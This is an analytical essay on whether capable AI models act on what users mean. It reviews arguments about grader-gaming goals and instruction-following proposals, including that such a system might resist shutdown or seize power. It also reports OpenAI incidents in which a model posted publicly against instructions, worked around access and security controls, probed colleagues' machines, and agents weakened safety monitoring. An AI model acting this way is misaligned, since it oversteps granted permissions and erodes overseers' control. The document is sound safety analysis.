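About a year later, Barnett restated the argument and admitted that careless wording had led readers to misunderstand it. He claimed that language models usually *carry out* instructions as the user meant them, rather than merely understanding them. This behaviour is direct evidence that a system can act on what it infers. Anyone who says that current models only predict human wishes and never follow them has to explain why the models so often do what people want.

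Training corrects a model's understanding and its conduct differently, which is one reason to expect it to understand people's wishes better than it follows them. A model that misunderstands people will make bad predictions across a huge range of text, and pre-training will correct those. Developers can reward a model for following people's wishes in as many cases as they like, but they correct its conduct only where a grader notices something wrong. The long-winded medical model that Mahmoud and colleagues trained, for example, could probably still recognise a concise answer.

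Another commenter on Barnett's essay argued that whether a system adopts the intended goal depends on how simple that goal is compared with others that would do equally well in training. Suppose each extra bit (one yes-or-no choice) needed to describe a goal halves the chance that training produces it. If "do what the user wants" takes 1,000 bits and "get high marks from the grader" takes 990, training is 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as likely to produce the second goal. A system that understands people well might need only 20 bits to describe the first goal, but if it needs only 10 for the second, the ratio is still 1,024. The numbers are invented and real training is messier, but the example shows why better understanding need not favour the intended goal.

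It is hard to tell from ordinary tasks whether a system's goal is to do what the user wants or to get high marks from the grader. If the two favour different actions in 1% of tasks, only about ten of every 1,000 successful tasks test the difference.

Vojta Kovarik, who shares much of MIRI's view, put the worry more precisely. Kovarik agrees that current language models care about people's preferences, but asks whether powerful systems will do so robustly. A system that cared robustly would have no competing goals, would apply people's preferences correctly in new situations, and would keep following them under much stronger optimisation. Kovarik thus accepts Barnett's evidence about present models but leaves open whether it will hold for systems that work for weeks without supervision.

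*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* takes a position between the two camps. It points out that image models can be reliable enough for practical use even though they classify pictures differently from people and make mistakes no person would. Systems with strange motives might be reliable enough too. The essay is more optimistic about this than Yudkowsky and Soares are, but still considers it extremely dangerous to depend on such motives to stop a system smarter than people from seeking power.

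### Making the user's meaning the main goal

A system might not act on everything it knows about its user, so developers could try to make following the user's meaning its main goal. *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* proposes this for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means a system with broad, roughly human abilities that sets its own sub-goals and keeps learning. The system would learn what people tend to mean by what they say, act on that meaning, and check with them before doing anything consequential. The essay calls this "do what I mean and check".

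Such a system is meant to act like a good employee. A good employee who was asked to set up a European division would show the boss the plan before committing the budget. Even an employee who was sure that the boss needed a holiday would ask before arranging one, because the boss would want to make that decision.

The proposal is attractive mainly because nobody has to write down all of human values in advance, and because a system that follows instructions will also follow an instruction to stop. If the first version is only roughly right, people can ask it how it would interpret various commands, find its mistakes and correct them. According to the essay, this would work only if AI improves slowly enough for people to make those corrections.

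The main objection is that "what I mean" has several readings. Suppose a user tells an assistant to delete old, backed-up, private files, and some of them are the monthly templates:

| Reading of "what I mean" | What the assistant does |
|---|---|
| What the latest instruction covers | Deletes the templates |
| What the user would say now if shown the templates | Keeps them |
| What the user will say in future | Keeps whatever the user might later ask for |
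| What the user wants most deeply | Perhaps replaces the whole filing system |

The essay proposes that the system respect past, present and future instructions together, so that it won't resist when the user changes their mind. It rejects both fixating on the latest instruction and guessing at the user's deepest wishes. Instructions from different times can conflict. A system that aims to carry out future instructions has a reason to stay on until they arrive, so it may resist an instruction to shut down. In an extreme case, it might seize power so that it can carry out any command, or manipulate the user into giving commands that suit it. The essay acknowledges these dangers and proposes questioning the system about them while it is still too weak to do much harm.

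Checking with the user would often settle which reading applies. An assistant that showed the user the templates would learn that it should keep them. But it has to notice that the templates might matter before it can ask about them, and coding agents often acted on vague instructions without asking. It is also unclear whose meaning counts when several people share a system. Each higher level of the do-what-I-mean hierarchy draws on more knowledge of the user, but no level determines which user to follow when two disagree.

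The proposal also assumes that developers can give a system this motive. Yudkowsky answered the idea of checking code by saying that programmers can get "do what I mean" wrong too. The proposal gives developers a simpler aim than all of human values, which should help, but they still have to motivate the system to act on what it knows people mean.

### Three ways to go against a user's wishes

Reports of misbehaving agents often group together failures that have different causes. In a *wrong guess*, the instructions leave something open and the system fills it in badly. In an *ignored instruction*, the user states a requirement clearly and the system does not follow it. In an *assumed permission*, the system concludes that it may do something the user never authorised.

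| Failure | Example in a clean-up | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong guess | The user mentions "the old folder", and the assistant empties the wrong one | A more exact instruction, a question or better inference |
| Ignored instruction | The user says to keep shared files, and the assistant deletes one | Training or controls that make the system follow the list |
| Assumed permission | The user asks for more space, and the assistant also cancels a paid backup service | A clear limit on the task, and a rule that being able to act does not imply permission |

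Guessing wrongly how to do an authorised task is different from assuming permission to go beyond it. An assistant that infers more from a request may infer extra permissions as well as extra restrictions. For example, it might reason that because the user wants space and the backup service takes up space, it is allowed to remove the service. Better inference would prevent this only if it included a better understanding of what the user had delegated.

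A longer list of requirements would prevent many wrong guesses about what users want, but would do little to stop a system from ignoring instructions. Users also have little reason to trust a system to follow unstated requirements if it ignores written ones.

Telling these failures apart requires knowing something about why the system acted. An assistant that deletes a shared file despite an instruction to keep it may have forgotten the instruction, misunderstood "shared", or decided that freeing storage space mattered more. Only the last would show that the assistant knew what the user wanted and acted against the user's wishes.

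### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes an internal model built to work on its own for very long periods. The model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. During limited use inside the company, it behaved in ways OpenAI's earlier tests had not captured, and OpenAI paused access to it.

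In one case, the model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It found a significant improvement. Its instructions were to post results only to Slack, OpenAI's internal messaging service, but the contest's instructions were to submit them on the public site GitHub. The model followed the contest's instructions and got past restrictions on outside access to do so. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other entrants had already seen the method, and several later record-setting entries credited it.

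The model ignored the instruction about where to post. The word "only" ruled out GitHub, and a model that can settle an open problem in geometry can surely understand a one-line instruction. The conflict with the contest's rules doesn't excuse this, because those rules were written for entrants in general, while the instruction about Slack was for this particular task.

The case is weaker evidence that the model knowingly went against its users. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training them to remember instructions helped them stay aligned for longer. If the model had forgotten the instruction about Slack, the failure was partly one of memory. Even so, the restrictions on outside access should have been a second sign that it was not supposed to publish anything.

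Earlier models also failed to post on GitHub, but OpenAI says this was because they were less persistent and gave up when they could not get through. Someone who looked only at what each model posted would have thought the earlier ones more obedient, when they may just have been less capable. This counts against the hopeful argument, because a more capable system can do more harm with the same disregard for an instruction.

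In another case, the model was working on a problem that other systems had already solved in private submissions, and it tried to obtain their solutions. When a security control blocked its first attempt, it deliberately worked around the control. On the first attempt, the model seems to have assumed it had permission, since nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that anyone had authorised it to read private submissions. Continuing after the block was closer to ignoring an instruction. The model said openly, both to the user and in its reasoning, that it was getting round the control, so it clearly knew about the restriction and went ahead anyway. Its openness suggests that it wasn't trying to deceive the user, and it may even have expected the user to approve.

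OpenAI then built a monitor that reviews whole runs instead of single actions and can pause the work and alert the user. It tested the new safeguards by replaying tasks on which the model had misbehaved. They caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI rated the ones they missed as low in severity. In one of these, the model assumed it had permission to explore other machines after noticing that a resource had disappeared. It had no good reason to do so, and some of the machines belonged to other employees, though it failed to enter those. In another, several processes had frozen and the model issued a command that would have stopped every process it had the power to stop, but the command timed out. This was more like a wrong guess, because clearing the blockage was arguably part of the job but the command was far too broad.

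ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) that OpenAI had described two recent cases in which agents also assumed permission, taking routine instructions as approval to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

### Why the incidents give no rates

A single clear case refutes the claim that a capable system always acts on what its user wants, even when the user has said it outright. The incidents also show that each of the three failures can occur in practice, and that one run can involve more than one.

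OpenAI's examples can't show how often any of this happens, because the company does not report how many runs the model completed or how many went wrong. Ten incidents would be a rate of 1% in 1,000 runs but 0.01% in 100,000. OpenAI also chose the examples to illustrate new problems, and the model was doing unusually long and difficult work. The replayed tasks are not a representative sample either, because the company picked ones that had gone wrong before. It reports no serious circumvention of safeguards in the several weeks after it began restoring access, which is encouraging but hard to interpret without the number of runs.

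The published cases also cannot show which failure is most common. Ignored instructions are fairly easy to find because a monitor or a reader can compare an action with a written instruction. But a wrong guess about something nobody wrote down may go unnoticed until the user looks for a missing template a month later.

To estimate how often a system ignores users' unstated wishes, researchers would need to examine a random sample of runs, including runs nobody complained about. They would also need to report separately on runs where following those wishes made the task harder to finish, because a system that aims only to finish would behave well in most of the others.
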